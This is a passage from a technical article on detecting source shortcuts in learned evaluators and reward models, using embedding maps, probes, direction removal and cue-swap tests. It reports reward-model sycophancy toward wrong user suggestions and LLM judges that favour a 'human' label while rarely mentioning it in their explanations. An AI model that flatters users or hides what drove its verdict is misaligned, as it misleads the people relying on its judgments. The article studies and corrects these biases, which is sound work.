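This loss penalises separating close neighbours much more than placing distant items together. If two close neighbours with p = 0.1 are so far apart in the plane that q = 0.01, they add 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 to the loss. If two distant items with p = 0.01 are so close that q = 0.1, they add 0.01 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.02. The second error is penalised only indirectly, because the q values sum to 1 and a larger q for one pair leaves less for the others. The method therefore keeps neighbours together but constrains large distances far less.

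The Student-t curve also widens the gaps between groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. For a similarity one hundredth as large as that of two coinciding points, a bell curve of the form exp(−d²) would put the points about 2.1 units apart, while the Student-t curve puts them about 10 apart. Moderately different groups can therefore appear with empty space between them.

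*UMAP* (2018) describes a related method that first builds a graph linking each item only to its k nearest neighbours (15 by default). The link from i to j has weight exp(−(d_ij − r_i)/s_i), where d_ij is the distance between the two items, r_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and s_i is a width fitted separately for each item. According to *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025), each weight can be interpreted as the probability that the link exists. UMAP then pulls linked items together in the plane and pushes each item away from a random sample of the others. It usually starts from a layout calculated from the graph instead of a random one. The min-dist setting controls how tightly the points can pack together and mostly affects the map's appearance.

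### What the maps distort

Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) applies t-SNE to artificial data with a known shape. When one of two clusters is ten times as spread out as the other, they look about the same size on the map, because the separate widths σ_i even out differences in density. Distances between clusters are also unreliable. In a set of three clusters with 50 points each, one pair is five times as far apart as another. The map shows this at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tried shows the spacing correctly. At a perplexity of 2, even pure noise appears to form dramatic clusters.

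*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters. For example, a researcher could conclude from a plot that an evaluator treats two speech datasets as similar and a music dataset as very different, even though the spacing may mean nothing.

The map can't show how strongly the items cluster either, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−C/2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the probabilities and the maps that t-SNE can produce stay the same.

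Suppose items from the same source are 1 unit apart and items from different sources are 2 units apart. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both gives 101 and 104, or distances of about 10.05 and 10.20. Items from different sources are now only 1.5% further apart than items from the same source, instead of twice as far apart, but the t-SNE map can still show the same two islands. Something similar can happen in real embeddings, because many unrelated features together add roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Clear islands can therefore appear whether the source is the main difference between items in the embedding or a minor one. Bergam and colleagues note that this property of t-SNE can be useful because it filters out noise. They found that UMAP lacks the exact property but also drew similar clusters for a real dataset and a version with much weaker clustering.

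They also prove that t-SNE cannot place one point extremely far from all the others, however unusual it is. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects the data onto a flat plane, kept most of them apart. A t-SNE plot could similarly place a few recordings from an unusual new source inside familiar clusters.

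A two-dimensional map of a large dataset will usually misplace some neighbours, whatever method produces it. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) represents a dataset as a graph that links neighbouring items. It proves that for almost all such graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other items apart grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

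In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 researchers, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) argue that these plots are still valuable for noticing things nobody thought to test, provided that a separate analysis then confirms them. Their examples include incorrect labels, duplicated samples and batch effects, the biologists' term for differences between sets of measurements made separately. All of these can also occur in collections of human ratings. For instance, if a plot of a speech dataset splits into two clusters, a developer might discover that the recordings came from two studios.

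### One map, two colourings

Figures for evaluators usually show the same plot twice, with the points coloured by source in one copy and by score in the other, as in Huang and colleagues' audio study.

A t-SNE or UMAP plot coloured by source can provide good evidence that the embedding encodes the source. In their ordinary form, these plots are computed without the source labels, which only determine the colours. Noise can produce islands, but there is no reason for those islands to match the sources. If nearly every island has a single colour, items from the same source do tend to be neighbours in the embedding.

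A t-SNE or UMAP map does not show that the score depends on the source. Like a probe, it uses only the embeddings, so two evaluators with the same encoder but different scoring heads have identical maps.

A plot coloured by human score is easy to misread when average ratings differ between sources. In the earlier example with averages of 2 and 4, one island would contain mostly low ratings and the other mostly high ones, even if the embedding held no information about quality apart from the source. A gradual change of colour inside each island is better evidence that the embedding represents quality.

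Huang and colleagues use a three-dimensional map in which height is the predicted score. They treat the separation of datasets at the same height as a sign of the shortcut. But clips at the same height have the same predicted score, so this separation could also appear if the scoring head ignored the dataset.

### Clusters that exist before training on ratings

A general-purpose encoder may already separate the sources. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 prompts from each of five datasets, covering business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing. They embedded the prompts with a general sentence encoder that they had not trained on any ratings, then grouped the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that does not use labels. The groups had a purity of 0.92, meaning 92% of the prompts came from the most common dataset in their group. Random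 groups would have a purity of little more than 0.20.

Each subject came from only one dataset, so the encoder may have been separating subjects rather than sources. Other results suggest it was doing some of both. When Zhang and colleagues clustered seven prompt datasets, several of which were general collections with overlapping content, purity was only 0.56. They also trained a classifier to recognise the five subjects from the embeddings. Its F1, averaged over subjects, was 0.964 when it was trained on both collections for each subject, but 0.740 when it was trained on one and tested on the other. The lower score is still far above the 0.20 expected from guessing, so the embeddings do represent the subject. Part of the drop probably reflects features of particular collections, though the two creative-writing collections also contained different tasks, which may have contributed.

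Source clusters in a trained evaluator may therefore come from its encoder instead of its training on ratings. Huang and colleagues' maps compare two trained models but leave out the frozen XLS-R features, so they cannot show whether the baseline's clusters were already present in those features.

### What a map can hide

An embedding can represent quality perfectly without any sign of it on the map. Suppose an embedding has 100 coordinates:

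- The first is 5 for items from source A and −5 for items from source B.
- The second is the item's quality, with a standard deviation of 1.
- The other 98 describe unrelated features, such as the speaker's voice or the topic, and also have a standard deviation of 1 each.

If the last 99 coordinates are independent of one another and of the source, each adds 2 on average to the squared distance between two items. The average squared distance is then 198 between items from the same source and 298 between items from different sources. Almost all of an item's nearest neighbours share its source, so a map will probably show two islands. Within an island, quality contributes only 2 of the 198, or about 1%, so items of similar quality are not much more likely than others to be neighbours. If the points were coloured by score, the colours within each island would look almost random. But a scoring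 head that uses only the second coordinate would still measure quality exactly and ignore the source.

A map can also make the sources look mixed when they are easy to separate. Suppose the first coordinate is now 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. The source adds only 0.04 to an average squared distance of 198, so it has almost no effect on which items are neighbours, and the islands disappear. But a classifier that checks whether the first coordinate is positive still identifies every item's source. A scoring head could also add a substantial bonus for one source by giving this coordinate a large weight. Something like this may explain why the datasets overlap in Huang and colleagues' map after adversarial training, although a linear probe could still identify most of them.

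Mixing the sources more thoroughly does not necessarily make a model better. In *Associative Domain Adaptation*, Haeusser, Frerix and colleagues (2017) trained digit classifiers on labelled photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits, for which the classifiers had no labels in training. They measured the distance between the two sets of embeddings with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average embeddings after a nonlinear transformation. A network trained to minimise MMD reached 0.04 but misclassified 28.5% or 34.1% of the handwritten digits (the paper gives both figures). Their own method, which aimed to match digits of the same class, left the embeddings further apart, with an MMD of 0.21, but misclassified only 2.4%. They also drew t-SNE maps, which they interpret only qualitatively.

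### Checks that make a plot more useful

The simplest check is to draw the map several times, varying the random seed and the perplexity (for t-SNE) or the number of neighbours (for UMAP). A pattern that appears in only one of these maps is poor evidence. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) did this with UMAP, making up to 1,000 maps of each of 31 datasets. On some datasets, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

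A pattern that appears in every run can still be false. In the same study, 1,000 maps of a single bell-shaped cloud of points were almost identical, but showed dense and sparse patches that came only from noise in the sample. Adding a small amount of random noise to the data before each run reduced these false patterns, and noise of 1% or 5% did little harm to the maps' accuracy on average. Mapping random subsets of the items is another option, but it tends to lose fine detail.

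A developer should also plot the same items' embeddings from the encoder before it was trained on ratings. If the source clusters look the same before and after, training on ratings did not create them. If they appear only afterwards, the training probably made the source more prominent, although this could be a side effect of learning a real difference in quality.

Comparing two maps by eye is unreliable, so it helps to measure the mixing directly with nearest-neighbour source purity. For each item, find its k nearest neighbours in the original embedding space, calculate the share that come from the same source, and average this share over all items. For example, take six recordings whose embeddings are single numbers, and let k be 2:

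| Recording's source | Embedding | Two nearest neighbours | Share from same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 (A), 4 (A) | 1.0 |
| A | 2 | 1 (A), 4 (A) | 1.0 |
| A | 4 | 5 (B), 2 (A) | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | 4 (A), 7 (B) | 0.5 |
| B | 7 | 5 (B), 9 (B) | 1.0 |
| B | 9 | 7 (B), 5 (B) | 1.0 |

The purity is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. If the embeddings were unrelated to the source, the purity would average about 0.40, because two of the other five recordings share each recording's source. Comparing purity with its chance level is essential when the sources differ in size. With 900 items from one source and 100 from another, purity would be about 0.82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1²).

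The calculation should use the original embeddings because the map can change which items are nearest neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton predicted the label of each handwritten digit from its single nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% with the original 784 coordinates and 5.13% on the t-SNE map, so the digits were slightly better separated on the map than in the original data. A map could also exaggerate the separation of sources.

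Purity is most informative when compared between the frozen encoder and the trained evaluator on the same items. A rise from 0.60 to 0.85, for instance, would show that training had made the source matter more to which items are neighbours. If purity fell to the chance level, the representation could still contain the source, because a coordinate as small as the ±0.1 in the earlier example barely affects purity.

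## What probes can show, and how to test whether the score uses the source

A probe may easily detect a source signal that is too small to affect which items are neighbours. But a probe, like a plot, cannot show whether the score depends on the source. Researchers test that by removing source information from the embedding, or changing a source cue in the item itself, and checking whether the score changes.

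### How to train and read a linear probe

A developer who wants to probe an evaluator for source freezes the encoder, embeds items whose sources are known, and trains a linear classifier on some of the embeddings. With two sources, A and B, the usual choice is logistic regression:

P(source is B) = σ( v · e(x) + c )

Training adjusts the weights v and the constant c to fit the known sources. The developer then measures the probe's accuracy on items left out of training.

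As in the audio study, this accuracy means little without a majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common source. If 900 of 1,000 items come from source A, the baseline is 90%, and only a higher accuracy is evidence that the embedding encodes the source.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

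A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer predicted parts of speech almost equally well, with accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random labels they reached 71.2% and 92.8%, so their selectivity was 26.0 and 4.5 points. The hidden layer mostly added capacity to memorise. Shrinking it from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy almost unchanged at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

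*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the standard baseline, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random labels. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. An embedding that clearly identifies each word makes random labels easy to learn with any probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest a similar reason why ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

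The method must be adapted for evaluators, because recordings and chatbot answers rarely repeat as words do. Giving each item its own random label would be useless, since no probe could predict the labels of new items. A developer could instead give random labels to something that recurs, such as the speaker. If a probe identifies the dataset for 90% of new recordings but also predicts the random speaker labels with 85% accuracy, it may be recognising individual voices and memorising which dataset each belongs to. Testing the probe on speakers left out of its training would show whether it relies on this.

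### Why a readable source may not affect the score

A tiny evaluator shows the gap between what an embedding encodes and what the score uses. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, (s, q), where s is 1 for items from source B and −1 for items from source A, and q is the item's quality. A probe that checks the sign of s identifies every source correctly. Now consider two scoring heads:

| Head's weights | Score of an item from A with quality 3 | Score of an item from B with quality 3 |
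|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The head with weights (0, 1) ignores the source, while the head with weights (0.5, 1) favours B by a full point. The probe's accuracy is 100% in both cases because the embeddings are the same.

Trained networks can encode properties that don't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help because it never varied. They then trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 82.9% accurate for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data, in which tense varied. Results for singular and plural subjects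 and objects were similar.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to 61–64%, still above chance. In an artificial task, they also inserted the letter "c" into half of the training strings at random. The letter was unrelated to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Detection was less accurate in smaller networks.

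To run the equivalent experiment on an evaluator, a developer would train it on a single dataset, where source cannot help predict ratings, and then probe it for differences between that dataset and others. The probe would probably still find them, because a general-purpose encoder may already separate the sources. As with plots, the developer should therefore probe the original encoder too and compare the results.

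Probe results can also change with the input. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether language models represent the difference between valid and impossible statistics. When a model read one claim alone, probes trained on one subject could separate valid from impossible statistics on another. Average separability was 0.87 and 0.88 in the two models tested, where 0.5 is chance. When the same claim appeared in a discussion with three other sources, separability fell to 0.52 and 0.56. A developer should therefore probe an evaluator on the same kind of input that it will score.

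An embedding can contain information about an item's source that a particular calculation may be unable to pick up. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined embeddings of skin-lesion photographs from a network trained with gradient reversal to remove information about which collection each image came from. Newly trained probes could still tell the two collections apart, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81. Of eight standard methods for flagging unfamiliar images, seven performed near or below chance on the same embeddings. This is limited reassurance for neural evaluators, because those methods use fixed formulas, whereas training can adjust a scoring head to whatever the embedding contains.

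### Removing a property to see whether it matters

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a test that goes from presence to use. They remove a property from the embedding, pass the edited embedding to the rest of the network, and measure how much the output changes. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
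2. Project every embedding onto the directions that the probe does not use, so that this probe no longer works.
3. Train a new probe on the edited embeddings and repeat, until a new probe does no better than the majority-class baseline.

Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain. Elazar and colleagues therefore also deleted the same number of random directions, and attributed only the additional damage to the property. They applied the test to BERT, a language model that predicts words, whose accuracy before any deletion was about 94%. The results, in per cent, were:

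| Property | Majority-class baseline | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
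| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified the start of a phrase far better than the baseline, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing the broad part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt prediction.

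The result for grammatical relations, which Elazar and colleagues count as evidence of use, is weaker than it looks. They had to delete 738 of the embedding's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did almost as much harm. The findings also depend on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the table. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries did hurt its predictions slightly more than removing random directions.

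Many researchers use a shorter version of this test and delete only the direction that a single probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose an embedding contains the same signal y twice, as (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y from the second copy just as well. If the rest of the network uses only the second copy, its output will not change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network does not use y.

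Jiang found this problem in small networks trained to track brackets and other simple sequences. In one network, a probe was 100% accurate before the deletion and again when refitted afterward. When Jiang removed every direction that a linear probe could use, two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while random deletions of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. These models are not evaluators, but the check is just as easy to run on an evaluator. After deleting a source direction, researchers can train a new probe before drawing any conclusion from an unchanged score.

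### Removing biases from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied this approach to reward models, both to measure their biases and to correct them. They tested five:

- three Skywork models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B;
- a model from the Allen Institute for AI, also built on Llama 3.1 8B;
- an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

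For each bias, they wrote pairs of answers that differed in one respect, such as being long or short. They took the embedding h of each answer from the final layer, just before the scoring head, and calculated the difference between the two averages:

p = (average h of long answers − average h of short answers), rescaled to length 1

They then removed this direction from every embedding:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

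The number p · h measures how far the embedding extends in direction p, and subtracting (p · h) p from the embedding sets it to zero. With a linear head w, this changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p), so the score stays the same if w · p = 0.

The pairs must be matched on quality, because otherwise the projection can create a source bias in an evaluator that had none. Suppose a developer calculated p for the two-number evaluator from all items in A and B, where the average quality is 2 in A and 4 in B. The average embeddings are (−1, 2) and (1, 4), so the difference is (2, 2) and p points equally towards source and quality. For two items of quality 3, projection changes the embedding of the item from B from (1, 3) to (−1, 1), and that of the item from A from (−1, 3) to (−2, 2). The head (0, 1), which used to score both items 3, now scores B's item 1 and A's item 2. With pairs of equal quality,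 p would be (1, 0), and both items would keep their score of 3.

### Length, uncertainty and position

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer. The incorrect and short correct answers averaged about 180 words, and the long ones 477. A model without length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. The percentages were:

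| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | Short correct answer, after | Long correct answer, before | Long correct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

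DeBERTa was responding to length when it appeared to recognise long correct answers, and it did no better than guessing once the length direction was removed. The four newer models marked down long answers, perhaps because their developers had tried to prevent a preference for length. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of them but had little effect on the Skywork model built on Llama.

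In the uncertainty test, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer lowered the rate at which the models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After projection, the drop was no more than 1.8 points in any model. The models still usually preferred a direct correct answer to a hesitant one, but much less consistently than before.

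Position bias, a preference for answers at a certain place in a list, was harder to remove. On multiple-choice questions, projection significantly reduced it in three of the five models. On mathematics questions, projection lowered the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. For the Skywork model built on Llama, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.6.

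Fein and colleagues then checked for side effects on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers the best available answer. Average accuracy was 70.1% before any projection and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards, including when they removed all three biases together. They report no significant loss, meaning that their test ruled out a loss of five points or more. Five points is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so smaller losses could matter. The length projection, for example, lowered the score of the Allen Institute's model by 1.9 points.

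Accuracy also depends only on the order of the answers, and the rewards themselves sometimes changed a lot. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction reduced the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2. This would matter to a developer training a language model on the rewards, because training depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

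In a further test, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. Removing the length direction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Another method, which estimates the effect of length over all prompts and subtracts it from the scores, cut the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 but left the within-prompt correlation at 0.116. A length correction can therefore look successful on pooled data but fail among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones the reward model has to choose between. In the same kind of test on mathematics problems, projection raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa.

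### Agreement with the user and the style of particular models

The method worked less well for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer to each question. On questions the reward models got right without a suggestion, the models preferred agreement with a wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction reduced this in many cases, but it also made the models worse at benefiting from a correct suggestion. On one set of questions, removing the direction from the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B cut the rate at which it accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions the model had originally got wrong, it also cut the rate at which a correct suggestion helped from 57.0% to 16.8%. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, so deleting the direction removes useful information along with the bias.

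The bias closest to a source shortcut is sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. To measure it, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was under ten others. For a model m, the style score of answer y to prompt x is

style_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s over the other nine models

where s_m is the log-probability that model m gives the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The score is high when an answer is more typical of m than of the other models. They then correlated it with the reward.

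The average size of the correlation over the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. Fein and colleagues call these correlations weak but statistically significant. Correlations of this size account for about 1% of the variance in the reward ranks. Some individual correlations were larger, up to 0.37 (about 14% of the variance) between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

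Correlation alone does not establish their claim that the rewards are contaminated by style, because answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may simply be better. All five reward models favoured these answers, including DeBERTa. It dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it cannot have learned that model's style from its training data, although it could have learned to reward a similar one. The calculation also pools answers to 2,400 prompts, and Bradley–Terry training does not make rewards comparable between prompts, so correlations within each prompt would be better evidence.

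Fein and colleagues class style sensitivity as resistant to linear correction, but they report no rewards after removing a style direction. Their evidence is a separability test like Jiang's refit. For length, a linear classifier distinguished the two kinds of answer in the Allen Institute's model with an AUC of 0.996, and after they removed one direction, a new classifier reached only 0.509. For style, the AUC started lower, between 0.659 and 0.850, and fell to between 0.534 and 0.621. Style was therefore harder to detect to begin with, but removing one direction eliminated most of what a linear classifier could detect. Whether removing it would also make the rewards less sensitive to style is an open question. Reducing one bias would not guarantee a better system, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that penalising length in training made a language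 model more overconfident.

### Suppressing individual neurons

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit neurons throughout the network instead of one direction at the end. They consider five features of an answer: its length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and word overlap with the prompt. Using 500 benchmark examples, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature, positively or negatively. When the reward model scores a new answer, they fix these neurons at their median values, so the neurons no longer respond to differences between answers. The edit affects less than 2% of the neurons in both models tested, mostly in the early layers.

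The effect on benchmarks was small. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 88.96% to 89.13% in one model and from 86.68% to 86.80% in the other. Among examples where the better answer was shorter, the second model's accuracy rose from 77.93% to 78.02%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.12%. Such a penalty usually lowers accuracy when the better answer is longer. The method of Shinoda and colleagues avoids this, as they emphasise, but an edit that has so little effect overall will also do little harm in those cases.

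Shinoda and colleagues found clearer benefits from using the edited reward models to choose training examples for language models. When trained on examples chosen by the first reward model, Llama 3 8B had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9% against a reference model with the edit and 37.5% without it. The length penalty gave 44.5%, although it lowered the unadjusted win rate. Because they select neurons by correlation rather than from matched pairs, some of those neurons may also carry information about quality. Their results show that a small edit can change a reward model's choices, but are weaker evidence about which features the original models relied on.

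### Changing the cue and keeping the content

The most direct test of reliance does not require access to the network's internals. A developer changes the source cue in an item, keeps everything else the same, and measures the change in score:

Δ = score(new cue, same content) − score(old cue, same content)

If an evaluator always gives identical inputs the same score, any difference in score when only the cue changes must come from the cue. Zouhar and colleagues ran this kind of test with year tags in COMET.

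In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to formatting. They produced 500 pairs of answers with identical wording, where only one answer in each pair had Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. They defined a reward model's format bias as the gap between its scores for the two answers. They also used the pairs to find ten internal features that respond to formatting. Suppressing these features in six reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on benchmark questions where the worse answer has the more attractive format.

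Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, to pick the better of two answers and explain why. They added a sentence to the prompt stating that a human had written one answer and a language model the other, then swapped these invented labels without changing the answers. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts.

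When the first answer had the "human" label, judges chose it 6 to 21 percentage points more often on the factual pairs and 7 to 45 points more often on the creative pairs. The judges mentioned the label in at most 2% of their explanations, so a developer who relied on those explanations would almost never have discovered the effect.

Any one of the smaller shifts could be due to chance. Swapping "male" and "female" labels produced shifts of up to 6 points in either direction, which suggests that shifts of this size can occur without a consistent preference. But the "human" label helped in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, which would rarely happen by chance. The figures may also understate how many verdicts changed, because changes for and against the "human" label cancel out in the difference between the two rates.

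These judges differ from the evaluators in earlier sections because their developers did not train them on ratings of items from a particular set of sources, and because the cue was a plain statement that they could use as evidence. The experiment shows how to test for reliance on a source, but its effect sizes do not apply to COMET or a speech-quality predictor.

For those evaluators, the cue is usually part of the item. A developer could add the background hum of one speech dataset to recordings from another, but the hum may also make the recordings sound worse. People would then need to rate both versions to show how much of the change in the evaluator's score is justified. If the hum lowers their ratings by 0.3 points and the evaluator's score by 0.9, the score has fallen 0.6 points too far. Reward models pose a similar problem, because rewriting an answer in another model's style can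 easily change its content.

### What each result allows one to conclude

A negative result is sometimes more informative than a positive one. For example, if no linear probe can distinguish two sources, their average embeddings must be practically the same, so a linear head cannot give one source a higher average score than the other.

| Result | Conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes do no better than the baseline, with plenty of items | A linear head cannot favour a source on average | Whether a nonlinear head could |
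| A probe beats the baseline, including on new speakers or prompts | The source is available to the scoring head | Whether the head uses it |
| Removing the source directions changes the scores more than removing random ones | The scores depend on something in those directions | Whether that is the source or a quality difference that goes with it |
| Removing them changes nothing, and a new probe fails | The scores do not depend on source information that a linear probe can read | Whether they depend on it in a nonlinear form |
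| Changing a cue changes the score, with the content fixed | The score relies on that cue | Whether people's ratings would change as much |
| Changing a cue does not change the score | The score does not rely on that cue in the items tested | Whether it relies on other traces of the source |

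## How well evaluators score items from unseen sources

In a held-out-source test, the developer sets aside a whole dataset, genre or author model, trains the evaluator on everything else, and then has it score the items from the held-out source. The developer doesn't need to know what the source cue is, as they would in a test that changes the cue. Repeating the test for each source shows whether one unusual source accounts for most of the errors.

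### Why a random split cannot replace the test

A random split leaves every source in the training data, so the earlier model that gives every item from A a 2 and every item from B a 4 does well on it. Suppose a third source, C, used the same cheap microphone as A, but its ratings average 3.5, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model gives all of C's recordings a 2, as it does A's. Its mean squared error on C is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, five times that of a model that always answers 3, and it cannot rank any two of C's recordings. The random split reveals neither problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar gap in text classifiers trained on 18 pooled datasets. Their AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out.

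The developer also has to decide what counts as a new source. A speech recording has a speaker, a synthesis system, a panel of listeners and a listening test, and an evaluation that holds out one of these may still use others that the model saw in training. The main track of the 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge included some new speakers, systems and listeners, but all the ratings came from the same large listening test. The organisers still call this track "in-domain" in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025). They describe even the "out-of-domain" track, which used Chinese speech, as somewhat in-domain, because competitors received 136 rated recordings from it.

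Two datasets with different names can also share recordings. In *WTMOS*, Duman and Dirik (2026) combined 19 speech datasets and found that all 1,500 recordings in one track of the 2024 VoiceMOS Challenge were already in their collection. If they had held out that track without removing the duplicates, they would have trained the evaluator on every test recording.

### What reward models memorise

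For a reward model, the source may be the language model that wrote an answer or the person who judged it. Verhoeven and colleagues examined both by measuring how much a reward model's success on each pair of answers depends on having trained on that pair. They used about 57,900 pairs from PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, and about 137,000 from COMMUNITY, where Llama 3.3 70B wrote every answer.

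They trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair appears in 20 of the subsets and is missing from the other five. For every pair, they then calculated its counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation = E[ P(correct) | pair in training data ] − E[ P(correct) | pair held out ]

P(correct) is the probability that a reward model assigns to the person's choice, and E is an average over reward models. If this probability averages 0.9 for the 20 models that trained on a pair and 0.3 for the five that did not, the pair's memorisation is 0.6.

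If a reward model has learned an author bonus, memorisation should be highest for pairs in which the usually weaker author won. The reward model described earlier gives model M's answers an 80% chance of beating model N's, whatever their content. When the person chose N's answer in a held-out pair, the reward model gives that choice a probability of 0.2. Training on the pair might raise this to 0.7, a memorisation of 0.5. When the person chose M's answer, the probability starts at 0.8 and can rise by at most 0.2.

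Verhoeven and colleagues found this pattern in PRISM. When a generally preferred model lost, the reward models were moderately less accurate on pairs they had trained on and much less accurate on held-out pairs. Accuracy was also lower when the same model had written both answers, so that any bonus for the author would cancel out, especially on the training pairs.

To compare author identity with other influences, they trained a small neural network to predict the three quantities from the differences between the two answers and from information about the user. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. The average size of each group's contribution in PRISM was:

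| Group of features | Probability when trained on the pair | Probability when held out | Memorisation | Variance in memorisation explained by this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author model | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2% |
| Strength of the person's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 21% |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1% |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0% |

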